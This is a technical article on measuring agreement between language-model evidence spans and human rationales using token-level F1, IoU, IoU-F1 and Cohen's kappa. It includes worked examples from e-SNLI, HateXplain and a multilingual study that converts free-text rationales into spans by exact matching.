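# Token-Level F1 Between Model-Cited Evidence and Human Rationales, and Its Limits for Paraphrased Rationales

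## Evidence spans, human rationales and plausibility

Token-level F1 measures the overlap between two selections of words from the same text. In research on explaining language models, one selection is the words a model cites in support of its answer, and the other is the words a person marked as supporting the same answer. The score runs from 0, when the selections share no words, to 1, when they are identical. Researchers commonly take a high score to mean that people would find the model's explanation convincing, a property they call plausibility.

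That reading depends on two assumptions. The first is that a person's reasons are a set of words in the text, but people who explain themselves freely often use words that the text does not contain. The second is that an explanation will convince people if it consists of the words a person would pick, which is an empirical question.

Much of the work uses natural language inference. In this task a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the label is then "neutral"). Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, use a pair about the weather. The premise is "It was raining, so she took an umbrella", and for the hypothesis they have "She used an umbrella because it was raining". The label is entailment. Here are a highlight, a free-text rationale and a model's evidence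 spans for that pair:

| Form | Where it comes from | For the umbrella pair |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | A person marks words in the input | raining, took, umbrella |
| Free-text rationale | A person writes a sentence | "The premise states rain and taking an umbrella, which supports the hypothesis." |
| Evidence spans | A model cites pieces of the input | "it was raining"; "took an umbrella" |

The free-text rationale is quoted from Banerjee and colleagues. The evidence spans are English translations of the quotations in their Hindi version of the example, and the highlight was invented for comparison.

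A human rationale is the reason a person gives for a label, either by highlighting parts of the input or by writing free text. An evidence span is a continuous piece of the input that a model cites for its answer. Highlights and evidence spans both consist of positions in the input, so we can count the positions they share. A free-text rationale has no such positions, and its words may differ from those in the input. For example, it might use "rain" and "taking" where the input has "raining" and "took".

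Free text can also depart much further from the input than that. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, give the example of a race dog that runs on a track in the premise and around his yard in the hypothesis. The label is contradiction, and the human explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard," which is general knowledge that neither sentence states. Wiegreffe and Marasović consider free text more expressive than highlights for this reason, and generally more readable. They also note that many authors call a model's selection a "rationale" too, while others avoid the word for machines because it implies human-like intent.

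### How a model's evidence arises

The older practice starts by giving each token (usually a word or part of one) an importance score, which estimates how much that token contributed to the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) groups the scoring methods into families. Some delete or mask a token and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's numerical representation. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the complex model's behaviour around a single input, and Shapley methods average a token's contribution over many combinations of other tokens.

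Scores of this kind rank the tokens without selecting any, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) kept as many top-ranked words as the annotator had marked in the same item. Their comparison therefore tests which words the method picks but not how many, since the human annotation sets that number.

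Current practice with language models is simpler. The researcher tells the model to quote the input. Banerjee and colleagues prompt for a label, then one to three short spans copied verbatim from the input, then a brief explanation, and they forbid paraphrase in the spans. This lets researchers locate each quotation in the input, then compare it with a highlight or mask it. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, chose quotations over free text for a similar reason. They argue that researchers have established methods for evaluating selections from the input but are still developing them for free text.

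Models differ widely in which words they pick as evidence. Fayyaz and colleagues show a contradictory pair in which five children play soccer in the premise and ten children play in the hypothesis. The human highlight consists of "five" and "ten". Mistral-7B picked "Five children" and "ten children", and GPT-4 Turbo picked "children" and "ten". Llama-3-8B picked "children" and "playing", leaving out both of the numbers that make the pair contradictory.

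Importance scores differ in kind from quotations because they are computed from the model's gradients or from how its output changes when the input is altered, while a quotation is more text from the same generator that wrote the answer. In the format of Banerjee and colleagues, the label comes before the evidence. Brandl and Eberle use that order for sentiment classification and the detection of forced labour, where they request evidence only after the model has classified the text correctly. For claim verification, they request the evidence first and the overall label afterwards. Neither order guarantees that the quoted words contributed to the label.

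### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work follows this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations and then used to explain another model's decisions. Its training encourages explanations that people would accept, but does not guarantee that they describe the other model. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the two properties. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes that the attached explanation shows how the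 model reached it, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

A highlight can also be faithful but implausible. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) recounts an earlier finding about SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise, got 67% of the labels right because certain words go with certain labels. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A faithful highlight for such a classifier would mark "sleeping", which most readers would not see as a reason for the label.

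An explanation can help people with a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept those answers and perform better, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works.

From this they conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-provided gold labels, because both bring in people's views of what the model ought to do. This rules out agreement with a human highlight, which records what a person thinks supports the label and contains no information about the model. Overlap with the highlight can at most bear on plausibility. Faithfulness needs other tests, chiefly masking the cited words and checking whether the answer changes.

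Jacovi and Goldberg were wary of plausibility as a goal in itself. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they describe it as the power to convince people of a prediction whether or not the model was correct, and they call pursuing it an ethical issue.

### How human highlights became a yardstick

People first collected highlights to train classifiers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to learn from fewer labelled examples. They reasoned that an annotator who has already read a text to classify it can mark the reasons with little extra effort. One of them marked 1,800 film reviews, averaging 8.55 phrases per review. For each marked phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original.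 At the largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

For this purpose, a highlight only has to be a useful hint. The guidelines told annotators to give convincing support for the label, and added, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Annotators could skim a plot summary even at the risk of missing something. An unmarked phrase in these reviews may therefore be good evidence.

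Researchers had been testing explanation methods on different datasets with different metrics, which made progress hard to track. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020) made human highlights a standard of comparison by putting seven existing datasets into one format, each with labels and human-marked evidence. The datasets cover articles on clinical trials (Evidence Inference), yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), film reviews, claim checking (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC), commonsense questions (CoS-E) and natural language inference (e-SNLI). Their average input length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in Evidence Inference. The benchmark scores a model's selected evidence by its agreement with the human selection, with token-level F1 among the measures, and has separate masking tests for faithfulness.

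DeYoung and colleagues called agreement with human highlights the simplest way to evaluate a model's selection, but said they did not claim their metrics were necessarily the best. They preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" because they did not want to privilege any one metric.

They also warned that the human rationales are in general sufficient for the label but not necessarily exhaustive. For parts of Evidence Inference, BoolQ and the film reviews, they had annotators go back and mark all the evidence. In the rest of those datasets, a model loses points for citing valid evidence that the annotator did not mark. Wiegreffe and Marasović find that typical instructions across the field also encourage annotators to mark a short, sufficient selection and do not push for all the evidence.

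### What the e-SNLI annotators did

e-SNLI matters here because it holds a highlight and a free-text rationale for the same item. Camburu and colleagues built it on SNLI with 6,325 crowd workers, who saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. A worker first highlighted the words that seemed essential for the label and then wrote an explanation with those words. The rules depended on the label:

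| Label | Words to highlight | What the written explanation had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that the premise does not contain |
| Contradiction | At least one in the premise and one in the hypothesis | At least one element behind the label, preferably all |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only | At least one element behind the label, preferably all |

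The annotator who marked only "five" and "ten" in the soccer pair therefore did the minimum the contradiction rule allows. For neutral pairs, annotators could not mark the premise at all. Camburu and colleagues adopted this rule to stress the asymmetry between premise and hypothesis and to keep workers from confusing the two. But if a model quotes the premise to explain a neutral label, the overlap drops however sensible the quotation is, because no annotator could have marked those words. DeYoung and colleagues list e-SNLI among the datasets whose highlights are more or less exhaustive by default, which seems to overstate their coverage, at least for neutral pairs.

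Workers writing the e-SNLI explanations had to reuse half of the highlighted words in the same spelling. Camburu and colleagues did not require all of them, because exact spelling might have forced ungrammatical sentences. Workers also had to use words they had not highlighted, to state a link between the key words. The instructions asked them to focus on the non-obvious elements rather than on what the hypothesis simply repeats from the premise. By design, an e-SNLI explanation therefore shares some words with its input but also departs from its wording.

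The explanations varied in quality. Camburu and colleagues had workers redo 11% of them for following an uninformative template, such as the whole premise joined to the whole hypothesis by "implies". Camburu and colleagues also graded a sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

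e-SNLI contains two kinds of human rationale, highlights and written explanations, and a researcher can score a model against either. DeYoung and colleagues used only the highlights. Banerjee and colleagues used the written explanations, which they first had to convert into positions in the input by matching words.

### Overlap as the usual proxy

Researchers still usually measure plausibility by overlap with human rationales. Sun describes agreement with human highlights as "commonly used as a proxy for plausibility". The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) treats a higher token-level F1 as greater plausibility. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, goes further and defines plausibility as how well a model's rationales align with human annotations. Brandl and Eberle also take human annotations as the ground truth for plausibility, but they replace F1 with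 Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

The toolkit in *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compares eight importance-score methods, using agreement with human highlights in place of people's judgments of the explanations for all three of its plausibility metrics. On film reviews, the Shapley-based method SHAP reached a token-level F1 of 0.316, while the other seven scored between 0.293 and 0.297. Dhaini and colleagues concluded that SHAP's explanations "align closely with human intuition". But an F1 of 0.316 is a modest overlap, and nobody had judged the explanations, since the 20 people in the user study rated the toolkit.

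Banerjee and colleagues are more careful with the word "plausibility". They call their F1 score "span agreement" because it measures shared words, whereas measuring perceived quality would require human judgement. Yet their title refers to a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness, and they use span agreement as a proxy for plausibility. They defend that use with human ratings of a subsample of the explanations.

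## How token-level F1 is computed and what moves it

### Counting positions

The umbrella pair is short enough to score by hand. Numbering its words gives each one a position, including words that occur twice:

| Sentence | Words and positions |
|---|---|
| Premise | It 1, was 2, raining 3, so 4, she 5, took 6, an 7, umbrella 8 |
| Hypothesis | She 9, used 10, an 11, umbrella 12, because 13, it 14, was 15, raining 16 |

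Let M be the set of positions in the premise that the model cites, and H the set that the person marked. The model cites "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", so M = {1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8}. The person marked "raining", "took" and "umbrella", so H = {3, 6, 8}. The two sets share three positions.

Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, |M∩H| / |M|, which comes to 3/6 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the person's words that the model also cited, |M∩H| / |H|, which comes to 3/3 = 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that lies closer to the lower of the two. It simplifies to:

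F1 = 2|M∩H| / (|M| + |H|)

For the umbrella pair this gives 6/9 = 0.67. Banerjee and colleagues use the same formula for span agreement. The formula is symmetric, so swapping the model's selection with the person's leaves the score unchanged. When both selections have the same number of tokens, precision, recall and F1 are equal.

A quotation can match more than one place in the text. The words "it was raining" also occur in the hypothesis, at positions 14 to 16. If the researcher's code marks every occurrence of the quotation, M grows to nine positions and F1 falls to 6/12 = 0.50, although the model's output is the same.

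Question-answering benchmarks usually avoid this problem by treating each answer as a bag of words, which counts each word but ignores its position. One question-answering scorer on Hugging Face lowercases the predicted and reference answers and removes punctuation and articles before comparing them. Ignoring position makes sense when the answer is a name or a date, because it doesn't matter where in the text the system found it.

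The location of cited evidence can matter. Suppose the model cites only "it was raining" from the hypothesis. Bag-of-words F1 is 2/6 = 0.33 because the citation shares "raining" with the human highlight, but F1 by position is 0 because the person highlighted that word in the premise. In natural language inference, the premise supports the label, so quoting the hypothesis is weaker evidence, and only F1 by position reflects this.

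### IoU and IoU-F1

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared tokens by all tokens that either side selected, |M∩H| / |M∪H|. In the umbrella pair it is 3/6 = 0.50. For a single text, IoU determines F1:

F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU)

If s is the number of shared tokens and a is |M| + |H|, the union contains a − s tokens, because a includes the shared ones twice. IoU is therefore s/(a − s), and putting this into the formula gives 2s/a, which is F1. The two scores therefore always rank selections from the same text in the same order.

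Average IoU and average F1 over several texts can rank two methods differently. Suppose one method reaches an IoU of 0.5 on each of two texts, and another reaches 1.0 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The second method has the higher average IoU (0.525 against 0.50) but the lower average F1 (0.55 against 0.67).

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues introduced a similarly named score, IoU-F1, which compares spans instead of tokens. It counts a model's span as a match if its IoU with any human span is above 0.5, then calculates F1 from the matches. They adopted it because they considered requiring exact matches too harsh.

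IoU-F1 can still be much lower than token-level F1. The highlight in the umbrella pair consists of three one-word spans. "It was raining" has an IoU of 1/3 with "raining", and "took an umbrella" has an IoU of 1/3 with both "took" and "umbrella". No spans match, so IoU-F1 is 0, while token-level F1 is 0.67. If the person had marked "took an umbrella" as one span, one span on each side would match, raising IoU-F1 to 0.50 and token-level F1 to 0.80.

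With short spans, it matters whether the overlap must exceed the threshold or only reach it. "An umbrella" and "umbrella" have an IoU of exactly 0.5, so they don't match under the ERASER rule, which requires an IoU above 0.5. *run eval iou*, a scoring script from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, counts spans that reach its threshold as matches.

The choice between token-level F1 and IoU-F1 can change how large an improvement looks. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, with the words behind each "hateful" or "offensive" label highlighted by annotators. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on these highlights so that its attention (internal weights over the input tokens) would fall on the same words. They report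 explainability 2.4 times better than the best earlier model, which is the ratio of the IoU-F1 scores, 0.539 and 0.222. Token-level F1 rose by 29%, from 0.506 to 0.651.

The threshold in IoU-F1 exaggerates changes that cross it. If IoU rose from 0.45 to 0.55 on every post, with one span per side, token-level F1 would rise from 0.62 to 0.71 and IoU-F1 from 0 to 1. The threshold can also hide changes that don't cross it. In *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, Tsukamoto and Li trained five versions of a classifier on the same dataset, once each. Token-level F1 ranged from 0.448 to 0.579, but IoU-F1 ranged only from 0.132 to 0.144.

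Published results do not always follow the formula printed with them. The appendix of *Disagreeing Rationales* defines IoU-F1 as 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), which is equal to token-level F1. Scores computed with that formula would therefore have a correlation of 1 with token-level F1, but the paper reports correlations of 0.78 on HateXplain and 0.90 on a Portuguese dataset.

That appendix gives formulas for a single post but no rule for averaging across posts. Averaging IoU over the posts and then converting it to F1 cannot explain the gap. Because the conversion 2x/(1 + x) is concave, the result would be at least as high as the average F1, whereas the IoU-F1 column is lower than the token-level F1 column in all 19 rows of the results. Pooling the tokens of all posts for one score but not for the other could produce a gap, though hardly one as wide as 0.120 against 0.411 on posts of this length.

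More likely, the results use the ERASER rule and the appendix formula is a mistake. The main text gives 50% as an example threshold. Three of the HateXplain rows also repeat figures published by Eilertsen and colleagues, who define a match as an overlap above 0.5.

Dhaini and colleagues seem to have done the opposite in their film-review comparison. They describe the 50% rule, but their IoU-F1 figures look like average plain IoU. The eight methods rank in the same order on IoU-F1 (0.185 to 0.206) as on token-level F1 (0.293 to 0.316). Converting the IoU-F1 range with the formula gives 0.31 to 0.34, close to the token-level F1 range. The figures may come from ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations on which Dhaini and colleagues built part of their toolkit. Its IoU measure has no threshold.

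### The length penalty

Suppose the person highlights 12 tokens and the model cites 3 of them and nothing else. Precision is 1, recall is 0.25, and F1 is 6/15 = 0.40. This score is well below what most readers would call good agreement, even though the person highlighted every token the model cited. If the person instead highlights 3 tokens and the model cites those plus 9 others, F1 is also 0.40, because it weights precision and recall equally.

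If the model selects m tokens and the human marks h, F1 cannot exceed 2·min(m, h)/(m + h). This ceiling affects any method with a fixed cutoff. If a researcher always keeps the five highest-ranked tokens, the best possible F1 is 0.40 when the human marked 20 tokens and 0.33 when the human marked one. The human selection can also be too short for reasons unrelated to the model, such as when word matching misses a paraphrase.

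Banerjee and colleagues give an example from Arabic fact-checking, where the claim is that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. The model cites two words, meaning "its capital is Cairo". The human rationale has seven words because it also includes the statement that Egypt is a country in North Africa. Masking the two words changes the model's answer from "supports" to "not enough info", so the answer depended on them. However, the citation omits the country's name, which the human rationale includes. Banerjee and colleagues call the case "honest but misaligned" and print a span agreement of 0.33. Their own formula gives 4/9 = 0.44 for two words out of seven. Either figure is low for a citation that lies wholly inside the human rationale and contains the words the answer depended on.

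The length penalty also encourages generous quotation. Adding one token increases |M| + |H| by one and the expected number of shared tokens by q, the probability that the token is in the human highlight. The expected F1 therefore rises whenever q is more than half of the current F1. At a score of 0.40, adding any word with a better than 20% chance of being in the highlight raises the expected score. Neighbouring words often have a better chance than that, so a method can raise its score by extending its quotations to whole phrases without locating the evidence any better.

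### The chance level

Two selections made at random also overlap. Suppose the model marks a share p of the tokens and the person a share h, independently of each other. They will on average share a fraction ph of all tokens, so the expected score is about:

F1 by chance = 2ph / (p + h)

If two people each mark the same proportion of a text at random, their F1 will be about equal to that proportion. They score about 0.10 if each marks a tenth of the text and about 0.50 if each marks half.

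For a given share h of tokens marked by the person, the chance-level F1 rises with p, the share the method cites. A method that picks tokens at random therefore scores best by citing all of them. Recall is then 1, precision is h, and F1 is 2h/(1 + h), which is 0.67 if the person marked half of the text but only 0.10 if they marked 5%. An F1 of 0.5 is below this baseline in the first case and far above it in the second, so scores from datasets with different highlight lengths are not comparable.

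Mathew and colleagues report that hateful or offensive posts in HateXplain have about 5.5 highlighted tokens each, and that posts average 23.4 tokens, so h, the fraction of tokens highlighted, is about 0.23. Citing the whole post would then give a token-level F1 of roughly 0.38, though this estimate is rough because the average post length includes posts without highlights. The four weakest baselines in the comparison by Eilertsen and colleagues score between 0.361 and 0.386, so they apparently agree with people about as well as a method that highlights everything.

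Published tables rarely include this baseline. Anyone with the highlights can compute it, and a score of 0.38 means little without it.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by treating each token as a yes-or-no decision that both sides make. Write p_o for the share of tokens on which the two decisions agree, including tokens that both sides leave out. The agreement expected by chance is p_e = ph + (1 − p)(1 − h). Kappa is the achieved part of the possible improvement over chance:

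κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

It is 1 for identical selections, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything worse. Take two texts of 100 tokens, both with an F1 of 0.5:

| | Each side marks 10 tokens | Each side marks 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens both sides mark | 5 | 25 |
| Tokens neither side marks | 85 | 25 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.82 | 0.50 |
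| Kappa | 0.44 | 0 |

The two sides share five times as many tokens as expected by chance when each has 10 tokens, but exactly as many as expected by chance when each has 50. F1 is the same in both cases because it ignores tokens that neither side includes.

Brandl and Eberle chose kappa over F1 for this reason. They object that F1 does not account for randomness and that it starts from a higher offset when the share of selected tokens is closer to half. If anything, this understates the problem, because the offset keeps rising beyond half. Two random selections of 80% of the tokens score about 0.80.

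Writing s for the share of tokens that both sides mark makes the relation between the two scores plain:

F1 = 2s / (p + h)

κ = (2s − 2ph) / (p + h − 2ph)

Kappa is F1 with the chance overlap, 2ph, subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator, where p and h are the shares of tokens marked by the model and the human. When both mark only a small part of a long text, 2ph is tiny and the two scores are nearly equal. Human agreement figures from DeYoung and colleagues are consistent with this. On BoolQ, whose texts average 3,583 tokens, F1 is 0.617 and kappa is 0.618. On e-SNLI, whose texts average 16 tokens, F1 is 0.799 and kappa is 0.743. The correction therefore matters most for short inputs, where people mark a large share of the words.

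Citing the whole text always gives a kappa of 0, so a model can no longer raise its score by quoting everything. But kappa still penalizes differences in length between the citation and the highlight. In a 100-token text, a 3-token citation inside a 12-token highlight has a kappa of 0.37, close to its F1 of 0.40.

### Scoring conventions

Even with the formula settled, researchers have to decide what counts as a token, which tokens to leave out, what to do with empty selections, how to average, and whose highlight to use. The umbrella pair shows the effect of the first two decisions. The selections are the same in every row:

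| What the researcher counts | Model | Person | Shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Words, without articles | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 26 | 19 | 19 | 0.84 |
| Words, without stop words ("it", "was", "an") | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

Stop words are common function words such as articles and pronouns. They affect F1 because models quote whole phrases, whereas people often mark single words. Dropping them is reasonable when the person just skipped an article, but some stop-word lists include "not" and "no", which can determine the label.

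Counting letters gives long words more weight. In the Cairo example, it raises the score from 0.44 to 0.59 when computed on the romanised text. Banerjee and colleagues describe counting words for English and characters for Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, so their English scores are in a different unit from the rest. Comparisons within one language are unaffected. Many classifiers use a third unit, word pieces, and split rare words into several of them, so a rare word split into three pieces counts three times. This is a concern for hate speech because it contains slurs and deliberate misspellings.

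If neither the model nor the human annotator selects anything, the formula gives 0/0, so someone has to choose a value. ferret sets IoU to 0, while RPI's citation-scoring script, *compute iou*, sets it to 1 on the reasoning that both sides agree there is nothing to cite. Excluding the item is also defensible.

How empty pairs are scored can matter more than any difference between models. HateXplain's annotators did not have to highlight anything in normal posts, which make up 7,814 of the 19,229 posts with a majority label. A model that cites nothing in those posts and averages 0.50 on the rest would score 0.30 overall if empty pairs count as 0, 0.70 if they count as 1, and 0.50 if the researcher leaves them out.

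There are two common ways to average F1 across texts. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each text and takes the mean, so every text has equal weight. Micro-averaging pools the tokens of all texts and computes F1 once, so texts with more selected tokens have more weight. Suppose the model and the human annotator mark the same 2 tokens in a short text (F1 of 1). In a long text, each marks 50 tokens, and 10 of these are shared (F1 of 0.20). The macro-average is 0.60 and the micro-average is 24/104 = 0.23. The ferret library can return either and defaults to the macro-average.

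A published F1 often differs from the harmonic mean of the published precision and recall. Eilertsen and colleagues, for example, report a precision of 0.937, a recall of 0.579 and an F1 of 0.651, but the harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.716. This need not be an error, because F1 may have been computed for each text and then averaged. That average cannot exceed the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall, and it is lower when the ratio of precision to recall varies from text to text.

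The last decision concerns the human side. When several people have highlighted the same text, H can be any one of their selections or some combination of them. Tsukamoto and Li illustrate the combinations with a six-word text in which one annotator marks words 1 and 3, another marks 1, 2 and 3, and the third marks 3 and 6. Take a model that cites words 1, 2 and 3:

| Human reference | Words in the reference | F1 |
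|---|---|---|
| Words that all three annotators marked | 3 | 0.50 |
| Each annotator in turn, averaged | varies | 0.73 |
| Words that a majority marked | 1, 3 | 0.80 |
| Words that any annotator marked | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.86 |
| The best-matching annotator | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |

The same citation can thus score anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00. Using the best-matching annotator is sensible because people can have different good reasons for the same label, and a model should not lose points for giving only one of them. But adding annotators can raise the score but never lower it, so results from datasets with three annotators and with eight are not comparable. Requiring unanimity has the opposite problem, because the reference is empty when there is no word that every annotator marked.

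The result of majority voting depends on how many people voted. Eilertsen and colleagues include a token if at least 50% of the annotators who gave a highlight marked it. Some HateXplain posts have highlights from three annotators, so a token needs two votes. Others have highlights from only two, so one vote is enough and the majority reference contains every token that either annotator marked.

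## Turning free-text rationales into spans by exact matching

To score a model against a free-text rationale, a researcher must first decide which words of the input the rationale refers to. In a May 2026 study, Banerjee and colleagues did this by finding word sequences that appear in identical form in both the rationale and the input. They describe each step and include worked examples, so readers can follow the procedure by hand.

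### The study and its prompt

The study is about the language of explanations. Companies often run a model on text in one language while the staff who audit it read its explanations in English. Banerjee and colleagues wanted to know what the switch to English does to the explanation, and compared three conditions:

| Condition | Input | Quoted evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | English | English |
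| Native explanation | Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali | Language of the input | Language of the input |
| English explanation | Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali | Language of the input | English |

The researchers used three tasks: natural language inference (e-SNLI), claim verification (FEVER) and hate speech detection (HateXplain). They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They translated the English test items and the written explanations in e-SNLI with NLLB-200, an open translation model. For each language, two bilingual annotators checked 50 translations. The share that fully kept its meaning ranged from 86% in Bengali to 92% in Chinese.

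The model receives the prompt described earlier and is asked for a label, one to three verbatim quotations and a brief explanation. Only the instruction about the explanation's language differs between the native and English explanation conditions.

Banerjee and colleagues say this instruction can affect the quotations, even though the model writes them before the explanation, because the instruction is already in the prompt when the model starts writing. They also tried asking for the explanation first. With Qwen writing English explanations, this changed span agreement by at most 0.007. The quotations changed somewhat more, with an average IoU between the two orders of 0.78 according to the main text and 0.87 according to the appendix.

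On e-SNLI and FEVER, the evidence quoted in English explanations often agreed more closely with the human spans, although it mattered less to the model's answer. The higher agreement depends on how the researchers obtained the human spans.

### The matching rule

For e-SNLI, the procedure has five steps:

1. Normalise the input and the rationale, so that equivalent Unicode characters, repeated spaces and (in English) capital letters make no difference.
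2. Join the premise and the hypothesis, then split the result and the rationale into tokens. These are words in English and characters in the other four languages.
3. Find all maximal sequences of rationale tokens that also occur in the input. A sequence is maximal if adding the next token on either side would break the match.
4. Discard any match that is only one token long.
5. Combine the input positions of the remaining matches. These positions are the human reference, H.

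The procedure does not reduce words to a stem or dictionary form, so "rain" and "raining" are different tokens. Banerjee and colleagues introduced the two-token minimum to avoid chance matches on common words and punctuation.

In FEVER, the human rationales are Wikipedia sentences that annotators chose as evidence. The researchers match these sentences against the claim and the accompanying context in the same way. When a whole sentence matches, the reference is much longer than the short quotations the prompt asks for, so a model that quotes the best 8 words of a 24-word sentence cannot get an F1 above 0.50.

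HateXplain already has highlights, so the English items need no matching. For the translations, the researchers transferred each highlight to the translated words that correspond to the highlighted English ones.

### The umbrella pair by hand

The rationale for the umbrella pair is "The premise states rain and taking an umbrella, which supports the hypothesis." Most of its 12 words do not occur in the premise or the hypothesis. "Rain" does not match "raining", and "taking" does not match "took". The only sequence of at least two words that also occurs in the input is "an umbrella", which is in both the premise and the hypothesis. With the earlier numbering, the rule therefore gives H = {7, 8, 11, 12}.

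Banerjee and colleagues report a different result. They match "raining" in the premise and "umbrella" in both sentences. Both are single words, which the two-token minimum should exclude, and "raining" does not occur in the rationale. They also omit the second "raining", at the end of the hypothesis, and put the second "umbrella" at position 14 when it is the twelfth word. Correcting that position gives H = {3, 8, 12}.

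For the model that cites "It was raining" and "took an umbrella", M is again {1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8}. Its score depends on the reference:

| Human reference | Positions | Shared with the model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated matching rule | 7, 8, 11, 12 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Printed alignment | 3, 8, 12 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Highlight of "raining", "took" and "umbrella" | 3, 6, 8 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Highlight of the same words the model cites | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 1.00 |

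Both highlights are hypothetical, but either would reasonably mark what the rationale is about. The rationale mentions the rain and taking the umbrella, and the model quotes exactly those two facts. The model's quotes still score only 0.40 under the stated rule because the person wrote "rain" and "taking".

Punctuation could lower the score further. The published normalisation steps do not include removing it. If the software splits text only at spaces, "umbrella," with a comma in the rationale does not match "umbrella." with a full stop in the premise. No two-word sequence then matches, H is empty, and the model scores 0.

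The Chinese example also includes single-token matches for the characters meaning "carry" and "umbrella". The Hindi and Bengali examples match whole words, though the rule specifies characters for those languages. Readers would need the code to know which version of the rule produced the published scores.

### How much of a rationale the matching finds

Coverage is the share of a rationale's tokens that exact substring matching finds in the input. Banerjee and colleagues report these averages:

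| Language | e-SNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The English coverage of 0.68 for FEVER is puzzling, because if the context included the evidence sentence, every word would match and coverage would be 1. The lower figure implies that much of the evidence was missing from the text the researchers searched, or appeared there in a different form.

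The English figure for e-SNLI seems high for the opposite reason. In the umbrella pair, the stated rule finds 2 of the rationale's 12 words, a coverage of 0.17. Real e-SNLI explanations often fare little better:

| Explanation | Label | What the stated rule finds | Words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." | Contradiction | a dog | 2 of 8 |
| "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." | Contradiction | holds a stick | 3 of 11 |
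| "Three is not two." | Contradiction | nothing | 0 of 4 |
| "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." | Neutral | nothing | 0 of 11 |
| "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." | Entailment | leans over a pickup truck; is touching | 7 of 12 |

The dog example comes from *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021). "Three is not two" comes from *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts e-SNLI explanations by type of reasoning. The other three examples come from Camburu and colleagues.

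Together, these three works print 20 e-SNLI items in enough detail to check by hand. Under the stated rule, average coverage on these items is about 0.40, and five of the 20 explanations have no match. Allowing single-word matches raises the average to about 0.60. The items are illustrations rather than a random sample, so their average may differ from the dataset's. Still, the gap suggests that the published 0.72 comes from a looser rule than the one in the appendix.

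Coverage also depends on the label. Among the 20 items, it averages 0.55 for entailment, 0.28 for neutral and 0.17 for contradiction, though there are only three contradictions. In a larger study, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) similarly found that the wording of explanations varies least for entailment and most for neutral pairs. They reason that people explain entailment by restating the two sentences, while the other labels require information not in the sentences. A matcher therefore tends to produce fuller references for entailment, so a model's average score partly depends on the mix of labels in the test set.

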